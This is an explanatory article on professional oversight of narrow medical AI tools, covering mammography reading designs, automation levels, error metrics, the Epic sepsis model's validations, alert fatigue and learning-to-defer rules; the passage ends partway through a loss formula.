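# Professional oversight of narrow AI tools: when and how human judgement is needed

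## What does it mean to keep a professional in the loop?

Professional oversight of AI tools means having a trained person, such as a radiologist or a social worker, check the software's output before or after it affects someone. Each tool does one job, such as looking for cancer on mammograms, finding polyps during a colonoscopy, estimating a hospital patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or scoring a report of suspected child neglect. Hospitals and public agencies mostly use these tools on the understanding that the professional has the final say. The value of that final say depends on what the professional sees, when they see it, and how well people check a machine that is usually right.

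Breast screening is a good example of the arrangement because its steps are explicit. A woman without symptoms attends an appointment, where a radiographer takes X-ray images of each breast. In European programmes, two radiologists typically read the images separately, a practice called double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets an all-clear letter. If both are worried, the service recalls her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. If they disagree, an arbitrator, who may be a third radiologist or a panel, decides whether to recall her.

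A tool can enter this sequence almost anywhere. It can score the images before anyone reads them, mark a suspicious spot while the first radiologist is looking, or stand in for a reader. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation by Ng and colleagues, on more than 280,000 mammograms from two countries, in which the tool counted as the second reader only when it agreed with the first radiologist. When the two disagreed, a second radiologist read the images as before. In the simulation, this removed up to 87% of second human readings and maintained screening performance. A programme in routine practice let both radiologists finish first. If they had agreed not to recall a woman but the tool flagged her images, the case went to the arbitrator. This step found roughly one extra cancer per 1,000 women.

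Both designs keep a human in the loop, but they differ in who can overrule whom. In the simulated one, the first radiologist overrules the tool by disagreeing with it, which brings in a colleague. If the radiologist and the tool miss the same tumour, nobody else looks. In the safety-net design, the tool can neither recall a woman nor clear one, and the worst it can do directly is send the arbitrator cases that did not need a second look. A third design involves no radiologist for some women. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short trade-news item, reports that Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that issues reports on normal screening mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. If such a tool clears a woman who has cancer, no one can overrule it that day.

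### Narrow tools, and how many there are

All of these are narrow tools, meaning AI models built for one defined task in one field. Each takes a known type of input, such as a mammogram or a set of vital signs, and returns one of a fixed set of possible outputs, usually a score, a category or a box on an image. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, takes any text and returns free text, and may answer the same question differently on different days.

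A hospital can run a narrow tool on ten thousand old mammograms and tell its radiologists how often it errs. By contrast, Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubts anyone can practically test every input to a generative system, and is considering an approach closer to how hospitals credential clinicians. Research on how people respond to machine advice uses both kinds of system. A finding about fluent, well-argued paragraphs from a chatbot may not apply to a box on an X-ray, so it matters which kind a study used.

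The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices gives a rough idea of how common narrow tools have become in medicine. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on the list as of September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%), followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. Mesko reports that none uses generative AI or a large language model. Most of the growth is recent, with 18 authorisations listed for 2016 and 335 for 2025. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same total and dates the newest decision to 29 June 2026. Older counts are slightly lower even for past years, partly because the FDA sometimes adds older devices late, as MedTech Dive notes.

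These are permissions to sell, and they are little evidence of use or benefit. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release on a peer-reviewed study of the same list, makes the same point about its own figures. The study's lead author, the radiologist Pouyan Golshani, attributes radiology's share partly to the fact that its images were already digital, in standard formats and sent to a reader's screen. There is very little evidence that the devices benefit patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals and found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The list also omits software that falls outside device regulation, including child-welfare scores and courts' risk tools.

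### What the person still sees and decides

When an AI tool sorts the radiology queue, it changes only the order of the studies, and the radiologist still reads each one in full. In one hospital deployment cited in the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, reordering cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lung. The radiologist still makes every diagnosis, but the tool now influences how long each patient waits. A simulation on chest X-rays found that the average wait for critical findings fell while the longest wait could grow, which makes sense, since a patient whose collapsed lung the tool misses moves towards the back of the queue. A scan's place at the top of the list also suggests to the reader that something is wrong, and the review raises the concern that trainees who see the alert first lose the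 chance to interpret the scan independently.

Some tools mark findings while the professional reads the image. The professional sees the whole image with the marks on it, and has to judge both the marked spots and everything left unmarked. In colonoscopy, the tool draws boxes on the live video. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited in Knowable Magazine, concluded that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. The endoscopist still steers the camera and decides what to remove, and the tool cannot mark a polyp that never comes into view.

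*Giving a second opinion afterwards.* The professional reads the case unaided and commits to an answer before seeing the tool's. The safety net in the screening example works like this. A lighter version compares the radiologist's finished report with the tool's findings and raises an alert only when the two conflict. The remaining decision is whether to reopen the case. This role saves no reading time, but it preserves an independent human judgement to compare with the tool's output.

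*Drafting the first report.* The professional starts from text that already contains a proposed answer, and accepts, edits or rejects it. a2z Radiology AI (2026) describes its product a2z-Drafter, certified in Europe, as detecting 182 findings on CT scans from head to pelvis and giving the radiologist a structured starting point. The product covers far more than one task, but its list of findings is still fixed. The company's footnote states that the physician independently reviews the complete study, but the software does not enforce this, so a hurried radiologist can read the draft before the images. The product is not on sale in the United States. Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its own drafting software had received this US designation, which brings priority review but is not a clearance. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare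 research and quality, sees such tools as part of a wider change in clinical work, from making decisions to reviewing them, with the clinician as "the final filter".

In autonomous use, the tool clears some or all cases alone, and its output takes effect without anyone reviewing each one. A deferral rule determines which cases go to a professional, who sees only those. Any human judgement about the cleared cases happened earlier, when someone chose the rule. Vara's software works this way, as does LumineticsCore, a tool for diabetic eye disease that IntuitionLabs calls the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

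### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers say a person is *in the loop* if nothing takes effect until they have reviewed or approved it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. The person is *out of the loop* if the system acts without anyone watching the individual case.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" simplify an older, more detailed scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests a single course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did. From level 8 upwards the person may never hear about it, and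 at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person. The boundary between in and on the loop lies between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the computer acts even if the person does not respond.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They argued that a single level cannot describe a whole system, because designers can automate to different degrees how it gathers information, analyses it, selects an action and carries the action out. In the queue-sorting tool, the ordering of the worklist runs at a high level because nobody approves it, while the diagnosis stays near level 1. If a hospital describes the tool as "human in the loop", that is true of the diagnosis but not of the waiting time. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper uses a similar scale, from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, and combines it with a second scale for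 the harm that follows if someone relies on a wrong output.

None of these scales measures how much effort the professional puts into checking. A radiologist who signs each draft after ten seconds and one who rereads every scan from scratch are both at level 5.

### Measuring a tool's errors

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how often the tool misses cancers and how often it flags women who don't have cancer. The counts below are illustrative, for a tool that reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

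| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Tool does not flag | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 54 of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%. Both sound reassuring. The radiologist at the screen, however, meets the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and that is 54 of 551, or about 10%. Nine flags in ten are false alarms. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. It comes to 95%, and a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99.4%.)

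Positive predictive value falls as a condition becomes rarer, because more of the people tested are healthy and can be flagged by mistake. In a clinic for women with a breast lump, where perhaps 1,000 in 10,000 have cancer, the same tool would flag 900 women with cancer and 450 without it, so two in three flags would be correct.

Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold* above which the tool flags a case. A lower threshold might catch 57 of the 60 cancers but double the false alarms to 994. No threshold is right on technical grounds alone, because choosing one means weighing missed cancers against needless recalls.

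A tool has good *calibration* if its scores match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives a large group of women a 10% risk of cancer, about 10% of them should turn out to have it. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reported half of each patient's true risk, the order would be correct, but a clinician who took the scores at face value would underestimate every risk. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer whom Knowable Magazine interviewed, wants tools to report their confidence in each case instead of only a yes or no. That would help only if the confidence figures were well calibrated.

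### Trusting too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong. It arises in two main ways, which writers do not always separate. *Automation bias* is letting the output replace finding and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist sees that the tool has marked a dense patch on a mammogram and calls the woman back for more tests without opening her earlier mammograms, which would have shown the same patch unchanged for six years. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a tool less closely than its error rate warrants, usually after a run of correct outputs. For example, after a brain-bleed detector has been right for months, a doctor starts to skim the scans it does not flag. AHRQ links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload, and notes the irony that hospitals often buy these tools to relieve those same problems.

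As a simple check, Kottler says someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts the tool's result 99 times in 100 when the tool is right only 95% of the time. With five wrong results in the hundred and only one rejection, at least four errors got through.

Those errors come in two forms. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because of a sepsis alert, although the patient's fast pulse came from pain after surgery. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a small bleed that the software missed. Bias and complacency can each produce either kind. Experience does not fully protect against them, since even experienced mammogram readers become less accurate in experiments that give them wrong advice.

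The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, which means discounting or ignoring the tool's output when it is right. According to the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, also in Knowable Magazine, physicians override the older rule-based alerts in medical records about half the time. Many of those overrides are surely correct, so the figure does not measure under-reliance. But a radiologist who has just dismissed nine false alarms is in a poor frame of mind to judge the tenth flag, and judging by the table, such runs of false alarms will be routine.

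### What automation leaves for the person

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, identified the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date grasp of the situation, both of which fade when the machine does the daily work. Losing the ability to do the task unaided is now called *deskilling*. If the company installed the computer because it outperforms the operator, it is also hard to see on what basis the operator should judge its decisions.

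Suppose the radiologist's task is to catch the cancers the tool missed. In the mammogram table, there are 6 among 9,449 unflagged examinations, or about one in 1,575, and they are probably not the easy ones to spot. A radiologist could work for days without coming across one, but would still have to look at each image as though it might show cancer.

The parallel with a control room is not exact. An operator facing a runaway process may have seconds to act and only instrument readings to go on, while a radiologist has the full image and can, in principle, redo the whole task. This makes meaningful checking possible, as it often was not for Bainbridge's operators, but redoing the task takes as long as reading without the tool. A service that adopts the tool to save radiologists' time is therefore counting on them to look less carefully at some of the images, even if no one has decided which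 ones.

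## What must the professional judge that the tool cannot?

A professional who uses a narrow tool still has to decide whether it suits the patient, how far its output should change the estimate they already had, and what to do for that patient. The hospital should decide where to set the alert threshold and when to switch the tool off, because no clinician at a bedside sees enough cases to make those decisions well. Sepsis prediction is a useful example of these judgements because researchers have tested the tools openly for years, and the doctor often knows things that are not yet in the medical record.

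### Does the tool fit this patient?

The label is the first place to look. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared a sepsis-flagging device from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. The clearance documents (FDA (2026)) limit the device to use alongside other information, never as the only basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. They also state that the company has not validated it for children, women in labour or maternity care, patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. There are good clinical reasons for such limits. Labour, for instance, raises the heart rate and white-cell count of healthy women, and both are also signs of infection. If a hospital used the software on its maternity ward anyway, a low score should not reassure staff.

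A patient can fit a tool's labelled use and still differ from the people whose data was used to build it. The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of medical-records software, performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A doctor treating someone on chemotherapy therefore has reason to be cautious about the model's output, even if the label doesn't exclude such patients.

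The tool may also lack an input it needs. Epic's current model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour of care without a complete blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four US health systems fell into this gap. No alert in that hour means nobody has assessed the risk yet.

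### How far should a flag move the estimate?

A tool's flags are right less often when the condition is rare, as the mammogram figures showed. The difference is large for a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
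| Chance that a flag is right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 9 of 108, or 8% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient has it | 20 of 740, or 2.7% | 1 of 892, or 0.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly if one works in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, which become 9 to 4, or 69%. A 1% risk is odds of 1 to 99, which become 9 to 99, or 8%.

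The "odds before" are the doctor's estimate for this patient, which may differ from the ward average because it can include facts the tool lacks. One patient's daughter says he has been confused since breakfast, and his skin looks mottled. Another has a fast pulse because a physiotherapist has just walked her down the corridor. The same flag should leave the doctor much more worried about the first patient. AHRQ describes this awareness of context as the human's expected contribution, and researchers have tried to measure how much it helps radiologists.

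But the multiplication works only if the doctor's prior estimate and the tool's flag are based on separate evidence. If the doctor suspects sepsis because of a fever and a fast pulse, and the tool flagged the patient because of the same fever and pulse, multiplying counts the evidence twice. This mistake is easy to make because, as AHRQ notes, people tend to examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already believe.

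How much a flag raises the odds of sepsis also depends on the patient's age. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) broke down the accuracy of Epic's current model by age at three hospitals near Boston. Among patients over 69, sensitivity was 67% and specificity 68%, so a flag roughly doubled the odds of sepsis. Among those under 34, sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99%, and a flag multiplied the odds by about 44, though this figure is shaky because only 54 of these patients had sepsis. An alert for a 25-year-old therefore deserves a prompt visit, even though sepsis is rare at that age, while one for an 80-year-old adds fairly little to what the doctor already knew.

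### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model used a regression formula to convert medical record data into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic had built it on pooled data from three healthcare organisations and reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately.

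The best-known test came from the University of Michigan. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 adult hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The AUC was 0.63. The hospital's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, and the published totals give these counts at that threshold:

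| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33%, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It nevertheless raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. (News coverage, including Tech Brew (2021), reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which is not what an AUC of 0.63 means.)

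The model was less useful than one would conclude from its 843 correct alerts, because clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those patients. The alert might therefore have made a difference in only one of every 38 flagged stays.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the large difference between Epic's and Michigan's results to how each had defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but he considered only Michigan's definition clinically meaningful.

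A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested the timing problem directly. It calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, three times, discarding more of the late scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
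| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In the last row, 5% of alerts were right when about 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so an early alert was almost no evidence of sepsis. Early scores also rest on less data, which would make any model less accurate, but that alone can hardly explain an AUC below 0.5. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, suspects that the model's inputs encoded the clinicians' own suspicion, as she explains in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). That would be the double-counting problem, in which a doctor orders antibiotics because she suspects sepsis, the order raises the score,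 and the score then appears to confirm her suspicion.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version uses a different technique (a large set of decision trees), and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

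The evidence on the new version is better. In the 2026 validation, covering 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues ran the old model in the background while the new one triggered the alerts. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. Epic seems to have fixed the worst fault. However, live alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert may itself have caused a patient to be counted as having sepsis. This could not have happened at the Boston hospitals, which had not yet shown the scores to staff, and Tuttle and colleagues still found an AUC of 0.86 there.

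Most alarms are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients in the four systems had sepsis. The validation did not measure whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### Why clinicians stop answering alerts

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after a long run of unhelpful ones. The name suggests tiredness or weak discipline, but much of it is a sensible response to the odds. Answering an alert takes time away from other patients. It is worth that time if

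chance the alert is right × chance nobody had noticed × benefit of noticing > cost of checking

For Epic's first model at Michigan, the product of the first two terms was 1 in 38, so a nurse who concluded from experience that these alerts were seldom useful was right.

An alert is even less likely to be correct when staff receive repeated alerts about the same patient. Most validations count each hospital stay once, using its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a flagged patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours. Measured that way, the positive predictive value of Epic's current model fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The four-system validation found a similar predictive value, 3% to 5%, over a 12-hour window. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, because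 she has to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment published in October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Even if each dismissal was reasonable, true alerts went unanswered along with false ones. Asking staff to be more vigilant does not change the inequality. A hospital can change it by alerting only on likelier cases, or by making each check less work, for instance by having a nurse do a quick bedside screen before anyone calls a doctor.

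### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is often cited as a success in contrast to Epic's failure. Its developers involved nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, and clinicians confirm its alerts in the software. The main outcome study, by Roy Adams and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to Physician's Weekly's summary, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the study analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7% after statistical adjustment. Those patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Medical Xpress (2022) reports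 that the difference in mortality was 4.5 points among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, and that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which now markets the technology.

These figures compare patients who all had TREWS and an alert, and who differed in how quickly a clinician responded. They do not show how many lives TREWS saves, though they are often read that way. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a later review, similarly describes a companion study from 2022 as having demonstrated that TREWS brought antibiotics forward by 1.85 hours. Nobody assigned response times at random. A quick confirmation may go with a quiet shift, an experienced nurse or a textbook case of sepsis, each of which could improve survival by itself. A slow one may go with a patient whose heart failure makes sepsis harder to recognise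 and to treat. Adjustment can deal with differences that the record captures, but the record probably does not capture how stretched the ward was. The bias could also run the other way, if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients.

Even if the result is causal, it would show only that responding quickly to a correct alert helps. A hospital buying the system would want to know the tool's overall effect, but the analysis included only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out the time staff spent on false alerts and any antibiotics they gave needlessly. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to randomly assign patients or wards to alerts or usual care.

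Few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review of tools for emergency departments, found that only three of its 11 studies examined what happened to patients after a hospital introduced the alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% under standard care. That is decent evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Bayesian Health's 2026 clearance does not establish whether its device benefits patients either, because the FDA found that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

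The October 2026 comment attributes much of TREWS's better record to the early involvement of clinicians, while warning against any single explanation. That may be right, but the best-known results for TREWS and Epic's model are not comparable. Michigan's researchers measured how well Epic's model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it, while the TREWS researchers measured what happened after correct alerts.

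### What should happen to this person?

Even when a tool accurately estimates the probability that a patient has a condition, the decision to treat also depends on the benefit and harm of treatment. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. In standard decision theory, treatment is worthwhile when the probability exceeds *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is three times the harm, the cut-off is 25%. A patient with a 12% probability of having the condition would get treatment in the first case but not in the second.

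A sepsis score does not account for how the harms and benefits of acting vary with the patient and the action, so the professional must judge them. An antibiotic that is safe for most people may damage failing kidneys. Someone near the end of life who has chosen comfort over further treatment may not want blood tests or intensive care, however likely sepsis is. At a 12% probability of sepsis, examining the patient is nearly always worthwhile, but a course of strong antibiotics may not be.

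Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives an example from thyroid care. A specialist examines a lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool could mean an unnecessary and possibly harmful biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and accepting possible liability if the tool proves right. Overriding the tool is therefore harder on the doctor than following it, which favours the biopsy whatever the patient would prefer.

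Toro-Tobon uses the case to criticise the whole arrangement. Clinicians already short of time and attention must interpret each output in light of the patient's clinical, cultural and moral situation, and must also catch the errors of a system whose workings they cannot see. He doubts that they can reliably do both. The objection is strong where it concerns catching errors, but it gives no reason to take the treatment decision away from the doctor and patient, since the tool has no information about what the patient wants.

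### What only the institution can judge

*Setting the threshold.* At Michigan, a hospital operations committee chose an alert score of 6 for Epic's first model, from the 5 to 8 range the company recommended. A vendor's recommendation is only a starting point, because the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases varies between hospitals. In the 2026 validation, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia, even after each had retrained the model on its own patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

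The choice of cut-off also depends on how many alerts staff will tolerate. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a 2016 study of an emergency department, describes a hospital where an earlier attempt to identify these patients had failed. Staff had overestimated how well a rule-based alert performed, and the first version of a triage nurse process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. To avoid repeating this with its new model, the hospital chose a cut-off that meant accepting a sensitivity of 76% instead of the planned 80%.

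Hospitals can also mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it substantially reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then hides a later, timely alert. A hospital would need to test muting on its own data before relying on it.

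*Validating locally.* Results varied across the four systems, so an average from other hospitals is a weak guide. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), the editorial that accompanied the 2021 study, had already discussed the importance of outside testing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the first version in two county emergency departments, concluded that a random alert would have had similar specificity.

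The cleanest method is to run the tool silently, as the Boston hospitals did, and compare its scores with what later happened to the patients. The hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy and lead time of a locally trained model varied considerably with the definition. The hospital also needs to discard scores produced after clinicians acted, check the results separately for groups such as the elderly, and count alerts per shift as well as per patient.

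Professionals must watch for *drift*, a change in a tool's accuracy after installation because the patients, the treatments or the way staff record data have changed. The COVID-19 pandemic clearly created these conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, yet the Epic sepsis model's daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

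Those nurses were right to report the volume of alerts. They could not have told from the ward whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the model's predictive value had dropped significantly as the mix of patients changed.

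No individual doctor would notice a smaller decline. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. A doctor who sees 20 patients with sepsis in a year would expect alerts for 10 instead of 12, and chance alone moves that number by about two in either direction. The missed patients are also the hardest to connect with the tool, since no alert appeared. A hospital with 2,500 cases a year would see 1,250 alerts instead of 1,500, a gap about ten times larger than chance variation. But it would detect that gap only if someone collected the cases and counted how many had triggered alerts.

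Wong and colleagues, writing about the pandemic, argue that health systems using sepsis alerts must be able to assess and disable them rapidly. Both are harder once a hospital has organised its care around the tool. Ideally, the researchers in the 2026 validation would have run both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts to find patients with sepsis. Such a hospital needs another screening method ready before it can turn the tool off.

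## How can cases be divided between the model and the professional?

A sepsis alert changes which patients get attention first, but clinicians remain responsible for all of them. To save more of its professionals' time, a service can adopt a deferral rule, under which the model decides some cases alone.

The oldest rule uses only the model's confidence. The model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. C. K. Chow worked out this idea in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose that abstaining carries a fixed penalty *c*, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains that the model should then answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the model answers only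 when its confidence is at least 95%.

The confidence rule goes wrong because it uses a fixed penalty for abstaining. That penalty has to cover everything that happens after the model abstains, including the chance that the professional gets the case wrong, but that chance varies from case to case. Some mammograms are hard for everyone. If the model is 70% sure about one and radiologists are right about such images 65% of the time, passing it on takes up a radiologist's time and makes the answer less likely to be right. The model may be 96% sure about another, while a radiologist who can open the woman's earlier images would almost never be wrong. The confidence rule sends the first mammogram to the radiologist and leaves the second to the model, when the reverse would be better.

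### Learning to defer

In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed training a model to take account of the person who would receive the case, an approach known as *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag gave it the mathematical form that much later work builds on. In their system, a *classifier*, *h*, predicts the answer from the case's features *x*, such as the pixels of an X-ray. A *rejector*, *r*, uses the same features to assign the decision to the model (0) or the professional (1). To train them, developers need records of past cases that include the features, the true answer *y* and the professional's answer *m*.

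Both parts share one loss, which is the average over all cases of

1{r(x) = 0} × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} × (1{m ≠ y} + c(x))

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. When the model decides, the system pays for the model's error. When it defers, it pays for the professional's error plus *c*(*x*), the cost of the professional's time on that case. This version counts all errors equally, but developers can give a missed cancer more weight than a needless recall.

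The optimal rule follows from comparing the two expected costs for each case. If the model decides, the expected cost is the chance that its best answer is wrong. If the professional decides, it is the chance that the professional is wrong, plus the cost of time. The system should therefore defer when

chance the professional is right − *c*(*x*) ≥ chance the model's best answer is right

The professional may know things that are not in *x*, such as what the patient's family has said. The rejector cannot use that information directly. It can only learn that professionals tend to do well on cases that look like this one.

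Developers cannot train a system on this loss directly. The loss counts errors, so a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, whereas training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the count. However, the rule that minimises the surrogate may not minimise the original loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, produces the optimal rule.

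Madras and colleagues combined two standard prediction losses, one for the model and one for the person, weighted by the rejector's output. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) state in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that this surrogate recovers a perfect division of cases if one of the models under consideration can achieve it. Real tasks seldom allow a perfect division, and Mozannar and Sontag point out that the surrogate is not consistent in general.

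Their own solution treats "defer" as one more label. For a task with two labels, cancer and no cancer, the network has three outputs that add up to 1. The loss for each training case, leaving aside the cost of time, is

−log(output for the true label) − 1{m = y} × log(output for "defer")

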